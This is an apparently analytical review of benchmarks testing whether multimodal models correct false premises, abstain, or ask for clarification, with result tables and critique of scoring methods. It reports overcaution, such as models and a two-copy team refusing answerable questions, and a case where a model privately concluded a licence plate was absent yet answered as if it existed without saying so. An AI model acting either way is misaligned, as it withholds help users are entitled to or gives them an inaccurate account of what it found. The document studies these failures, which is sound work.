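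A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's free-text replies, handles unusual wording better. It still needs a scoring rule, and benchmarks use different ones. ISEval requires a reply to identify the error, TRAPSBench checks for abstention, and *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks for correction in conversations of ten questions about one image. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same wrong description. For example, a user might ask whether the bus in a photo is at a station, when the vehicle is a train. The rules would treat the possible replies as follows.

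| Reply | Identifies the error (ISEval) | Corrects the premise (FPCO-Dialog) | Abstains (TRAPSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a train, not a bus, but yes, it's at a station." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The train is at a station." | Probably not | Yes | No |
| "Yes, it is." | No | No | No |
| "I can't tell." | No | Unclear | Yes |

The first reply is the best, but it would fail a test of abstention. Percentages from these benchmarks therefore can't be compared with one another, even for the same model.

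Silent repair, as in the second reply, may be common. For the $N_c$ problems that ISEval classes as conflicts between text and image, a model judge also labels whether each reply follows the image, the text or neither. Yang and colleagues report the share of replies that follow the image, $P_V = N_V/N_c$, and the share that follow the text, $P_T = N_T/N_c$. GPT-4o followed the image in 55% of these problems but pointed out the error in only 3%.

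TRAPSBench uses a panel of three judges from different companies and takes the majority verdict. The judges extract numerical answers, and ordinary code compares them with the simulator's record. The judges see only text, so they can't misread the video. But they also can't check a model's reason for abstaining, so a model that blames poor lighting when a wall blocks the view gets full credit.

Their instructions reasonably count a reply that hedges but commits to an answer as an answer. They also count a reply of "neither" to a question with two choices as an abstention, which is awkward because "neither" can be a confident claim. Pramono and colleagues describe one model as correctly hesitating when it predicted that a ball "will not enter either bin", but the question offered "somewhere else" as a third choice, so the model had in effect picked it.

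### How far judges agree with people

The three judges agreed unanimously on between 88.3% and 99.5% of replies, depending on the dataset and the task. Raw agreement can be flattering when one verdict is much more common than the other, so researchers usually report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the chance agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

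FPCO-Dialog's two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 97.3% of 151,200 replies to false premises. GPT-5.4 labelled 37.9% as corrections and Gemini 37.0%. If they had labelled replies independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 53.1%, so kappa is 0.94. When the user had misplaced an object, the judges agreed on 95.2% of replies, but kappa was only 0.81 because both labelled most of those replies as non-corrections and would often have agreed by chance.

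In TRAPSBench, kappa was at least 0.84 for every task, but that figure measures only agreement between judges, so it would not reveal errors the judges share. Ma and colleagues more usefully compared their judges with people. Two of the researchers labelled 360 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. Kappa between a judge and a person ranged from 0.832 to 0.855, almost the same as the 0.859 between the two people. The judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.960, which suggests that they share some tendencies that people don't. Bias towards their own replies appears to be a small problem, because neither judge's rank among the 20 models changed when Ma and colleagues scored its replies using only the other judge.

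These figures measure only whether a reply corrects a known error, and the people who judged this had helped design the benchmark. Pramono and colleagues compared a judge with two people on a different task, classifying what had gone wrong when models answered unanswerable questions. The judge matched human labels 93.1% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93.8% of the time. But the judge found only 5 of the 13 replies that admitted the answer was unknowable and then gave one anyway. Its accuracy on that label was still 92% because such replies were rare. An abstention judge has to classify the same kind of borderline reply, so its overall accuracy can be high even if it often gets these replies wrong.

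Checklists can replace a single yes/no verdict. Choi and colleagues used them for ordinary forum questions, with partial credit for each point. A checklist for the train example could give one point for naming the mistake and another for answering the question, so the first reply in the table would earn both points and the third only one. However, a long reply can collect points by covering every possibility, and a valid objection that the checklist's author did not foresee earns nothing.

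### Is it wrong to answer without correcting?

Ma and colleagues use "cooperation" for a reply that answers the main question without correcting the premise, and they decline to call it an error. Their main measure, CorrTP@K, is the share of false-premise questions up to question $K$ that the model corrects:

$$\text{CorrTP@}K = \frac{\text{corrected questions with a false premise, up to question } K}{\text{all questions with a false premise, up to question } K}.$$

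A second measure, TurnCorr@K, is the correction rate at question $K$ alone, which shows whether a model stops correcting as the conversation goes on. CorrFP@K is the rate of needless corrections when the premise is sound, and it averaged about 1% across models. But the sound questions always come first, so this rate doesn't show whether a model starts wrongly correcting sound premises after it has been given a false one. A sound question near the end would test that.

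The argument for tolerating cooperation comes from the study of conversation. Ma and colleagues draw on work by the philosopher David Lewis and others on accommodation, in which a listener accepts what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who hears "I have to collect my sister" does not stop to check that the speaker has a sister. The parallel is imperfect, because the listener has no reason to doubt that the sister exists, while a model may be able to detect that the vehicle is not a bus. But people also let visible mistakes pass. If a guest asks for the name of the man in the blue tie, and the only man in a tie is wearing a purple one, most hosts will just give his name.

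In such cases, the description only has to identify the right thing. One FPCO-Dialog question asked whether a road bicycle "on the right" had drop handlebars. The position was wrong, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still usefully confirmed that the bicycle had them. An assistant that corrected every such slip would be tiresome.

However, a cooperative reply gives no evidence that the model noticed the error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't separate harmless accommodation from a failure to detect the error. Some cooperative replies also repeat the mistake. Asked about a "red" train that was green, GPT-4o confirmed that the "red passenger train" was on a curve. Asked about a "bus" on the tracks, GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which at least did not repeat the word. Neither reply would help a blind user relying on the description. A correction can also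 be very short. Qwen3.6-Plus needed one sentence to explain that a "sedan" was a pickup truck and say which way it was facing.

Whether cooperation is a fault should depend on what happens if the user goes on believing the premise. Let $p$ be the chance that the user believes it and acts on it, $h$ the harm if they do, and $k$ the cost of the interruption. A correction is worth making when

$$p\,h > k.$$

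For the colour of a tie, both $p$ and $h$ are close to zero. If a user asks how many of "these paracetamol tablets" to take and the photo shows a box of ibuprofen, a model that gives a dose without mentioning the mix-up has failed badly, even if the dose is right for ibuprofen.

A benchmark could record this by giving each false premise a weight $h_i$ for the likely harm, including the chance that the user would act on it. With $c_i = 1$ for a correction and 0 otherwise, the score would be

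$$W = \frac{\sum_i h_i c_i}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

An ordinary correction rate can rank models in the wrong order when some errors matter more than others. If a test contains nine wrong colours, each with a weight of 1, and one wrong medicine with a weight of 91, a model that corrects only the colours has a correction rate of 90% but a weighted score of 9%. A model that corrects only the medicine has a correction rate of 10% but a weighted score of 91%.

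The weights would be rough, and annotators would need to set them before seeing any replies. The score would also need separate entries for whether the reply answered the main question, whether it repeated the false premise, and how often the model made needless corrections on controls. If a model didn't mention the mistake, a follow-up question in a fresh conversation, such as "Is there a bus in this photo?", would help show whether it could have recognised it. The right weight would still depend on who is asking. The colour of a train hardly matters to someone admiring a photo, but it does matter to someone who has been told to board the red one.

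## Do models correct questions that assume something false?

Multimodal models often answer such questions as if the assumption were true, though how often depends on what is wrong. In a September 2026 test of 20 models, they corrected a wrong name for an object more than half the time, but a wrong location about one time in seven. On flawed maths problems, the best of ten models from 2025 pointed out about a fifth of the errors when the prompt didn't tell it to look for them. The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the leading models of December 2026.

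### The effect of being told to look

Yang and colleagues gave the altered maths problems in ISEval to ten models, with and without an instruction to check the premises. The instruction raised the share of errors that GPT-4o pointed out from 4.7% to 55.1%. The share rose from 22.0% to 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8.4% to 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Without the instruction, the six open models pointed out between 3.7% and 5.9% of the errors.

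| Type of error | GPT-4o, not told | GPT-4o, told | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 16.7% | 84.3% | 51.0% | 83.7% |
| Unclear reference | 3.3% | 55.3% | 23.7% | 66.0% |
| Misused term | 4.3% | 64.0% | 21.0% | 61.7% |
| Missing condition | 4.3% | 48.0% | 16.7% | 45.7% |
| Irrelevant detail | 0.0% | 39.0% | 14.3% | 69.0% |
| Bad wording | 1.0% | 56.3% | 13.7% | 50.3% |
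| Conflicting conditions | 3.3% | 39.0% | 13.3% | 27.7% |

When they weren't told to look for errors, all ten models did best on problems with faulty reasoning. These problems contain a wrong calculation, so a model that works out the answer itself gets a different number and has to resolve the discrepancy. Other errors are easier to overlook. For example, a model that reads about a square with "a radius of 10 cm" can treat 10 cm as the side length and continue.

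Irrelevant details and missing conditions that the image may supply count as "errors" in ISEval, although they are harmless. They explain little of the low rates, because without those two types GPT-4o's rate would be 5.7% and Gemini's 24.5%.

The harmless items matter more for the results with the instruction. When given the instruction, Gemini objected to 69% of the irrelevant details but only 28% of the conflicting conditions, which are real contradictions. So some of the added criticism is of solvable problems.

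The grading also favoured the prompted replies. Without the instruction, a reply had to describe the conflict clearly and logically, but with the instruction it only had to acknowledge it. That probably widened the gap, though it can hardly account for GPT-4o's 50-point difference.

### Wrong names, colours and places

Most of ISEval's errors are in the text, whereas those in FPCO-Dialog contradict a photo. Ma and colleagues built FPCO-Dialog's ten-question conversations around 1,080 photos of people, vehicles, animals and food. From the fourth question on, each conversation repeats a mistake, usually a change of one word. The mistake is about what something is in a third of the conversations (a train becomes a bus), an attribute such as colour in another third, and where something is in the rest. The prompt's only instruction is to answer from the image and the conversation so far.

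On average, the 20 models corrected 56% of the wrong identities, 41% of the wrong attributes and 15% of the wrong locations. They needlessly corrected about 1% of the sound questions.

The low figure for locations may reflect the phrases as much as the models. For example, one question wrongly placed a pizza "near an oven" but asked only about the colour of its crust. Ma and colleagues also tried two other sets of mistakes on 30 images with three models, which corrected 59% of the wrong locations. In the main test, even the best model corrected only 34% the first time a wrong location came up. Locations were still corrected least often in the small trial, but identities and attributes were almost level, at 75% and 73%.

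Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, covered a wider range of premises. They sorted them into thirteen kinds at three levels:

- **Perception:** whether something exists, its visual attributes, its number, its state, written text and the meaning of symbols.
- **Relations and context:** position, interaction, parts and wholes, emotion and the type of scene.
- **Reasoning:** logical relations and common sense.

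The published scores cover the levels but not the separate kinds. All four open models in the comparison did best on premises about logic and common sense. The two stronger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, did worst on relations and context, while the two older LLaVA models did worst on perception.

Half of the questions had sound premises, so the models' results on each half can be calculated from the published precision figures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught about 81% of the false premises about logic and common sense, 67% of those about perception and 55% of those about relations and context. At each level it wrongly rejected about 12% of the sound premises. These rates count every reply as a judgment on the premise, so they are not comparable with ISEval's rates for models given no reason to check for errors.

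A model can often reject a premise that contradicts common sense without using the image, which may be why that level was easiest. The way Li and colleagues built the questions could also have affected the scores. One model wrote a short caption for each photo, and a language model then replaced a fact in the caption with a false one. If the caption mentions a red car and the question mentions a blue one, the premise is false only if the photo contains no blue car.

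### Differences between models and the effect of repetition

In FPCO-Dialog, correction rates ranged from 1% for a small LLaVA model to 69% for Qwen-VL-Max. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The column for all errors averages the correction rates across the seven questions with a mistake, and the last two columns show how often each model corrected the mistake at its first and last appearance.

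| Model | Identity | Attribute | Location | All errors | Question 4 | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96% | 80% | 31% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 77% | 23% | 65.4% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 31% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 20% | 58.7% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 46% | 13% | 48.2% | 50.6% | 47.5% |
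| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 37% | 9% | 29.4% | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29% | 16% | 6% | 16.9% | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 9% | 1% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 8.3% |

Newer models did not correct false assumptions more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both GPT-5 models scored far below GPT-4o. Style is a more likely cause of the GPT-5 models' low scores than a worse ability to tell a train from a bus, since some of GPT-5.4's published replies are only a few words long, such as "Toward the left." The scores may also have been lowered by Ma and colleagues' limits on reply length, which were 512 tokens or more for the GPT-5 models. OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning towards such limits, so some replies may have been cut short or empty.

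Some models corrected false assumptions less often with repetition, while others did not change. The correction rate fell by at least five percentage points between question 4 and question 10 for ten of the 20 models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest drop, at 16 points. GPT-5.4 dropped 10 points, mostly by question 6.

A falling correction rate could have two explanations. A model that has already explained that the "bus" is a train may not repeat the correction, as most people wouldn't. Or the model may have left the mistake uncorrected at first and then followed its own earlier answer, which stays in the conversation. The averages do not separate the two, but the number of conversations in which a model corrected the mistake at least once would help.

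The test is also unusual because it begins with three correct questions. A user who says "train" three times and then "bus" contradicts themselves, and a model could detect that from the text alone. Real users who mistake a train for a bus would probably call it a bus from the start.

### From a false premise to an invented answer

In FPCO-Dialog, the thing the user asks about is always in the photo, even if the description is wrong. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests questions that name something absent. The researchers drew on work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that witnesses who are asked a question that presupposes an object are more likely to report later that they saw it.

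The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 258 photos. For each photo, a model picked one object that was present and another that was absent but easy to confuse with it, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Each photo has four questions: two ask whether an object is there, and two assume an absent object is there and ask where it is. Ten models answered the questions, and five of them also answered in a reasoning mode, writing out intermediate steps first. The first results column below averages all 15 sets.

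| Example question | Correct reply | All results | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There is no television | 72.8% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

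Reasoning slightly improved answers to direct questions about the confusable object, but it made models much worse at rejecting questions that assumed the object was present. Qwen3.5-Plus's score on those questions fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. For two of the five models, the reasoning version was trained separately, so reasoning is not the only difference. But Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within two other models, from minimal to high, and more reasoning did not steadily improve the results.

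One of Qwen3.5-Plus's replies shows how a false premise can lead a model to invent a fact. The photo shows a street sign and a "For Rent" sign, but no licence plate.

1. The user asks whether the licence plate is to the left or the right of the street sign. Both of the answers on offer are false.
2. The model looks for a plate and does not find one. It writes, "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question."
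3. It then considers what the user might have meant. If the user took the "For Rent" sign for a plate, the answer would be "right". If they meant another sign, which reads "Chapman Court", it would be "left".
4. It replies that the licence plate is to the right of the street sign. The reply mentions neither the "For Rent" sign nor the model's own conclusion that there is no plate.

The model had the correct response by step 2, but the user sees only the last line and cannot tell that the plate was a guess about a different object.

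The newspaper example is milder. When asked where the magazine was, the same model described the folded paper on a person's lap as "a newspaper or a large magazine" and replied that the magazine was in the lower half. A person might well give the same answer, and it would have helped someone who had misnamed the newspaper to find it, so the 43.5% includes some replies that just go along with a wrong word. The television question is a fairer test because nothing in the photo resembles a television, and models still failed it in more than a quarter of cases.

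The labels appear sound, as Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 99% of the supposedly absent objects were absent. When a judge from another company graded the replies that the ten models gave without reasoning, their average on the hardest question fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

### Questions that still have an answer

A question can sometimes be answered even if it assumes something false. If someone calls a photograph a painting by Picasso and asks what is in the centre, a model can still name the object there. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such questions and on others that a false premise makes unanswerable, such as what a dog is holding when there is no dog. The benchmark dates from July 2026 and has more than 41,000 image-question pairs in total.

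On the answerable questions, a model gets full credit for the right answer even if it doesn't mention the mistake. In FPCO-Dialog, the same answer would count as a failure to correct. The table gives accuracy on the answerable questions and the refusal rate on the unanswerable ones, each in three formats.

| Model | Answerable: yes/no | Answerable: multiple choice | Answerable: open | Unanswerable: yes/no | Unanswerable: multiple choice | Unanswerable: open |
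|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 98% | 92% | 44% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72% | 90% | 78% | 46% | 26% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 76% | 80% | 46% | 18% | 60% |
| o1 | 70% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 62% | 22% | 60% | 2% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 58% | 64% | 12% | 20% | 10% |

Most models could disregard a misleading remark. Qwen3.5-27B answered 92% of the open questions correctly and refused to answer 84% of the open questions that had no answer, so one model can do both well.

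Models refused far fewer of the unanswerable questions when these came with a list of options. Qwen3.5-27B refused only 16% of them, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 60% to 18%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 34% to 2%. A list of options implies that one of them is right, which is itself a false premise when the question is unanswerable.

Claude Opus 4.6 has the opposite problem: it answered 82% of the yes/no questions correctly despite the misleading remark, but only 22% of the open-ended ones. It may have objected to the remark without answering the question, but we can't confirm this from accuracy alone.

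Nearly all the published rates are multiples of two percentage points, which is what a sample of 50 questions per cell would produce. If that is the sample size, a gap of less than about 20 points between two models could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are also hard to reconcile with those from FPCO-Dialog, since it refused only 10% of the open questions with a false premise here but corrected 80% of wrong identities there.

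### Why models go along with the premise

The simplest explanation, weak perception, accounts for some of the failures. In FPCO-Dialog, models corrected 50% of wrong attributes in photos of a single object but 34% in photos where several objects overlapped, as expected if they struggled to see which colour belonged to which object. Their correction rate for wrong identities did not fall when objects overlapped.

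PVFH-Bench makes it possible to put a rough limit on how much perception explains. When the five reasoning models faced a direct question about the confusable object, they wrongly said it was there in 18.8% of cases. When the question took the object for granted, they failed in 59.8%. Even if every misperceived object led to a failure, misperception would account for at most

$$\frac{18.8}{59.8} \approx 31\%$$

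of the failures. In the rest, the same model had correctly denied that the object was there when somebody asked. Models also accept false premises when there is no image to misread. *MultiHoax* (2025), a set of text questions with false premises, reports accuracies of 48% for a Claude model and 23% for GPT-4, although some of those errors may come from gaps in the models' knowledge.

Another possibility is that models rely on the user's wording. The newspaper example fits this, since the model was uncertain about what the image showed and adopted the user's word. When Wang and colleagues had a model classify such failures, the most common kind was treating a real object as evidence for the absent one. But this reliance can't be general, because Qwen-VL-Max corrected 96% of wrong identities even though the user repeated the mistake seven times.

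Training that rewards giving an answer could have the same effect. If nearly every training question has an answer, as Davis argued of earlier systems, a model learns to supply one. The effect of adding options in MMOOC seems to fit this explanation. So does the licence plate example, where the model's written reasoning rejected what the user said but the model answered anyway. However, written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, and none of these experiments varied what the original training rewarded.

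Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether practice helps. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with true and false premises and rewarded correct verdicts. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. By the same calculation as before, it caught about 70% of the false premises, up from 64%, and rejected slightly fewer of the true ones. Lack of practice was therefore part of this model's problem, but the training eliminated only a minority of its misses.

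Existing tests make it hard to separate trust in the question from the pressure to answer, because the questions in PVFH-Bench both assume the object is present and offer only two answers. Adding a third option would help, as in "Is the licence plate to the left of the sign, to the right of it, or not in the photo?" If models correctly chose "not in the photo", the main problem would have been the lack of a suitable option. If they still chose left or right, mentioning a licence plate would be enough to mislead them.

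## Do models decline or ask when information is missing?

Leading models of 2025 rarely declined to answer unless the prompt pushed them to, and models in these tests seldom asked for a better photo or a clearer question. The right reply depends on whether the photo is incomplete or the question is unclear. If a shopper asks, "How much is the kettle?" and the price tag is outside the frame, the model should say so or ask for another photo. If the photo shows three kettles with three price tags, the model can ask which one the shopper means or give all three prices.

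### Declining to answer

Madhusudhan and colleagues gave three models the answerable and unanswerable items in MM-AQA. The ordinary prompt let the models abstain but did not mention that option. A second prompt required a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a third warned of the consequences of wrong answers. The researchers also built teams in which one copy of a model proposed an answer and another approved it or replaced it with "I don't know".

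In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of answerable items the model got right, and the second is the percentage of unanswerable items on which it abstained.

| Items | Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From MMMU | Ordinary prompt | 60.7 / 1.2 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 50.0 / 4.0 |
| From MMMU | Confidence rating | 57.7 / 26.6 | 62.8 / 39.0 | 49.0 / 8.3 |
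| From MMMU | Warning | 59.7 / 41.7 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 47.3 / 18.2 |
| From MMMU | Warning and rating | 56.7 / 56.7 | 60.8 / 42.3 | 46.7 / 22.5 |
| From MMMU | Team, ordinary prompt | 38.2 / 82.9 | 53.6 / 61.7 | 36.0 / 56.2 |
| Long documents | Ordinary prompt | 67.3 / 17.0 | 62.9 / 2.0 | 58.2 / 3.6 |
| Long documents | Confidence rating | 66.2 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 58.6 | 58.0 / 13.6 |
| Long documents | Warning | 64.6 / 71.2 | 61.2 / 53.5 | 59.8 / 37.9 |
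| Long documents | Warning and rating | 63.8 / 75.7 | 61.1 / 59.0 | 59.6 / 39.8 |
| Long documents | Team, ordinary prompt | 46.2 / 85.2 | 55.8 / 69.4 | 45.0 / 64.4 |

On the documents, the warning raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable items by 54 points but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by less than three points. Madhusudhan and colleagues infer that the models have some sense of their uncertainty but suppress it by default.

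The confidence ratings are harder to interpret because the models usually still gave an answer. The researchers counted any reply rated 3 or lower as an abstention. They chose that cut-off because it gave the best results on these same items. A user would benefit only if the software hid low-rated answers or displayed the rating.

The teams abstained most often, but much of that abstention was indiscriminate. The published rates imply that the Claude team declined about 50% of the answerable MMMU items and 83% of the unanswerable ones, a gap of 33 points. Claude on its own, with the warning, declined about 5% and 42%, a gap of 37 points. The second copy of Claude therefore made the system more reluctant to answer without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5 did benefit from a second copy, with a gap of about 26 points alone with the warning and 40 points as a team. Letting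 the copies argue for up to three rounds did not consistently improve on a single check.

Under another instruction, Claude had to identify the available and missing evidence before deciding whether to answer. On the MMMU items, it then answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones, both higher than with the warning. On the documents, the same instruction made it too cautious, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46.4%.

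Madhusudhan and colleagues stress that no system exceeded 65% on both measures. That threshold is a little unfair, since no model got more than about 68% of the answerable questions right under any prompt. Claude with the warning missed the threshold by 0.4 points on the documents, mainly because the questions were hard.

### Which gaps models notice

The researchers also broke down Claude's results by the kind of change that made an item unanswerable. For this breakdown, they used both the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

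| Items | Change | Number | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From MMMU | Question asks for something the image cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
| From MMMU | Question contradicts itself or allows several answers | 48 | 45.8% |
| From MMMU | Image darkened, blurred or crossed by bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| From MMMU | Image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Long documents | Pages, figures or values hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
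| Long documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Long documents | Question about a period the document does not cover | 54 | 64.8% |
| Long documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

Claude detected absent evidence in the documents more often than corrupted or contradictory evidence, but on the MMMU items, masked and cropped images produced the fewest abstentions. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when a gap is obvious, such as a missing page, and try to recover an answer when fragments remain. A masked diagram still has visible parts, and its question still sounds reasonable.

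The answer options, which only the MMMU items had, are another likely reason. Other models have answered close to half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, without any image, so the options may have given Claude some basis for choosing an answer even when most of the diagram was gone. They could also explain part of the overall difference between the two sets, since Claude abstained on 47% of the unanswerable MMMU items and 75% of the document items in this setup. Running the MMMU items again without options would show how much they matter.

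### Asking for a better view

When a user can easily supply what is missing, asking for it is more useful than only declining to answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would ask. It adapted seven existing datasets that include both a poor view of something and better ones. In one, toy blocks hide an object and later frames show the blocks sliding aside. Others have blurred photos, unfinished sketches, objects seen from an unhelpful angle, and video frames from before the important moment.

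The main test works as follows:

1. The model sees the least informative image and a question such as "What is this object?"
2. It chooses from a list with four possible answers, "I do not know", and one or more requests, such as moving the blocks.
3. If it chooses a valid request, it gets a new image and chooses again.
4. The test ends when the model names an object, abstains or uses up its requests. Only the correct name counts as a success.

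The models averaged 98.3% accuracy when shown the unobstructed objects, but 8.2% when the objects began behind blocks. With the blocks in place, 15 of the 22 models scored zero, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Across all seven datasets, average accuracy was 79.8% when the models were given the clear images and about 17.5% when they had to ask for them.

"I do not know" also counted as a failure, so the low scores do not mean that models usually invented an answer. For someone holding the camera, that reply is much better than a wrong name, and it might prompt them to move the blocks. The team had also removed every item that at least a quarter of the models' first attempts got right, to avoid counting lucky guesses and easy images as successes. This lowers the scores by design, but it can't explain why models that recognised almost every object when it was visible did not ask to see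 it when it was hidden.

The averages also don't show how a model succeeded. GPT-5.2 scored 93.6% on tightly cropped everyday photos while making almost no requests, so it must have recognised nearly all the objects from the crop. De Min and colleagues suspect that the proprietary models had seen these photos in training. These models may also be better at recognising objects, since the filter was based on all 22 models and would have kept crops that only the strongest could recognise. Either way, more than half of GPT-5.2's overall average of 24.8% comes from this dataset, where its score doesn't measure asking for help.

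Some smaller models often chose requests. To test whether the choices depended on what the requests said, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with meaningless ones from other datasets, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. Of the six models they compared, three had seldom made requests, and their rates fell by 60% to 90%. The three that had made more requests kept choosing them, and one, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, increased its rate from 37% to 49%. These models apparently chose almost any option over "I do not know". Since they were also among the few that scored above zero on the hidden objects, some of the 8.2% probably came from lucky guesses.

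Adding a hint suited to each dataset, such as a suggestion that moving the blocks might reveal the object, raised average accuracy by 8.3 points to 25.8%, which was still no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, models kept making requests until they had none left, even though a clear view may already have appeared.

Choosing from a list of options is an unnatural way to ask for help, so the team also let models reply freely to a smaller set of questions. The open models made a valid suggestion in 0.9% to 10.7% of their replies. They did best with poor image quality, where the most successful model asked for a better picture 36% of the time, which is mildly encouraging for people who send blurred photos. Almost none suggested turning an object round.

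### Refusing more often without judging better

It is easy to make a model refuse more often, and a test without answerable questions for comparison can make this look like better judgement. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions that supposedly can't be answered from the image. On average, 28 models refused 21.3% of them. Llama 3.2 90B refused the most (55.3%), and QVQ-72B, a reasoning model of similar size, refused the least (7.4%).

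The average is low partly because of how the team chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, and then included those five models in the test. They also treated refusal as the right response to some questions where it would be unhelpful. For example, one question asks why elephants have gathered by the water. The photo can't establish the reason, but "probably to drink" is a sensible reply if the model presents it as a guess. About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things. Most people would answer nearly all of these, and most models refused fewer than 5% of them.

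One of the team's experiments avoids these problems because it compares responses to the same questions with good and bad images. Adding random noise generally made five open models less likely to refuse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models could still make out enough of the picture to judge that they understood it. This explanation fits Claude's behaviour with masked diagrams. Lowering the contrast had mixed effects.

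*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) used 900 questions from MoHoBench to study what makes models refuse. It tested three small open models, first without any instruction and then with an instruction to refuse and explain why if the image did not provide enough evidence. The table gives the refusal rates without the instruction and with it placed before the question.

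| Type of question | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs context from outside the image | 26.6% → 63.1% | 45.0% → 83.8% | 57.2% → 80.6% |
| False premise | 28.2% → 67.0% | 62.8% → 88.8% | 71.3% → 88.3% |
| Vague description | 4.9% → 16.2% | 7.0% → 42.2% | 17.3% → 56.8% |
| Subjective or philosophical | 1.3% → 23.6% | 2.6% → 51.8% | 6.2% → 44.3% |

Without the instruction, all three models were much more likely to refuse when the image lacked the necessary context than when the wording was vague. The instruction raised every refusal rate, including those for matters of opinion, so some of the increase was simply compliance with the instruction. A vaguer instruction, to refuse any request that "should not be answered", raised InternVL3-2B's overall refusal rate by 41 points, compared with 27 for the instruction about evidence. An instruction to refuse only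 harmful requests should not have affected these harmless questions. It mostly had little effect, but it raised InternVL3-2B's rate by 13 points.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Moving the request about evidence from before the question to after it lowered the two InternVL models' refusal rates by about 8 points and raised Qwen's by 15. These net shifts understate the instability, because some questions went from refusal to answer while others went the other way. Across the three instructions, the move changed whether a model answered on 14% to 24% of the questions. The models' decisions to refuse therefore depended on more than whether the evidence was there.

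Further training had larger effects. Training on example refusals raised the models' refusal rates without any instruction from 14–35% to 88–95%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised Qwen's rate to 89% but InternVL3-8B's only to 31%. Many refusals were also muddled. After one form of training, a third of InternVL3-2B's replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

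Suresh and colleagues checked for needless refusals by asking the trained models to describe 176 images. The models never refused, and their accuracy on MMMU barely changed. But describing an image is very different from answering the kinds of questions the models had learned to refuse. A harder control would use similar questions that the image does answer, such as how many of the elephants are in the water. MM-AQA includes such controls, which revealed the Claude team's needless abstentions.

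The researchers also changed the models' behaviour without training or instructions. They compared a model's internal activity on questions it refused with its activity on questions it answered, then added the difference to its activity as it processed new questions. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 points, while adding random changes of the same size did not have this effect. As with the other methods, the controls were too easy to show whether the extra refusals were selective.

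### When a question could refer to several things

If there are three buses in a photo, "What colour is the bus?" is an underspecified question even when the photo is perfect. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, wrote 500 questions of this kind about real photos, avoiding scenes in which one candidate stood out. They sorted the replies into three groups:

- **Explicit:** the reply asks which bus the user means or describes more than one.
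- **Implicit:** it describes one bus but identifies it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue."
- **High risk:** it gives one answer with no sign that there are other buses.

Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their replies were explicit. GPT-4o had the highest rate of explicit replies among the models, at 43.3%. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time.

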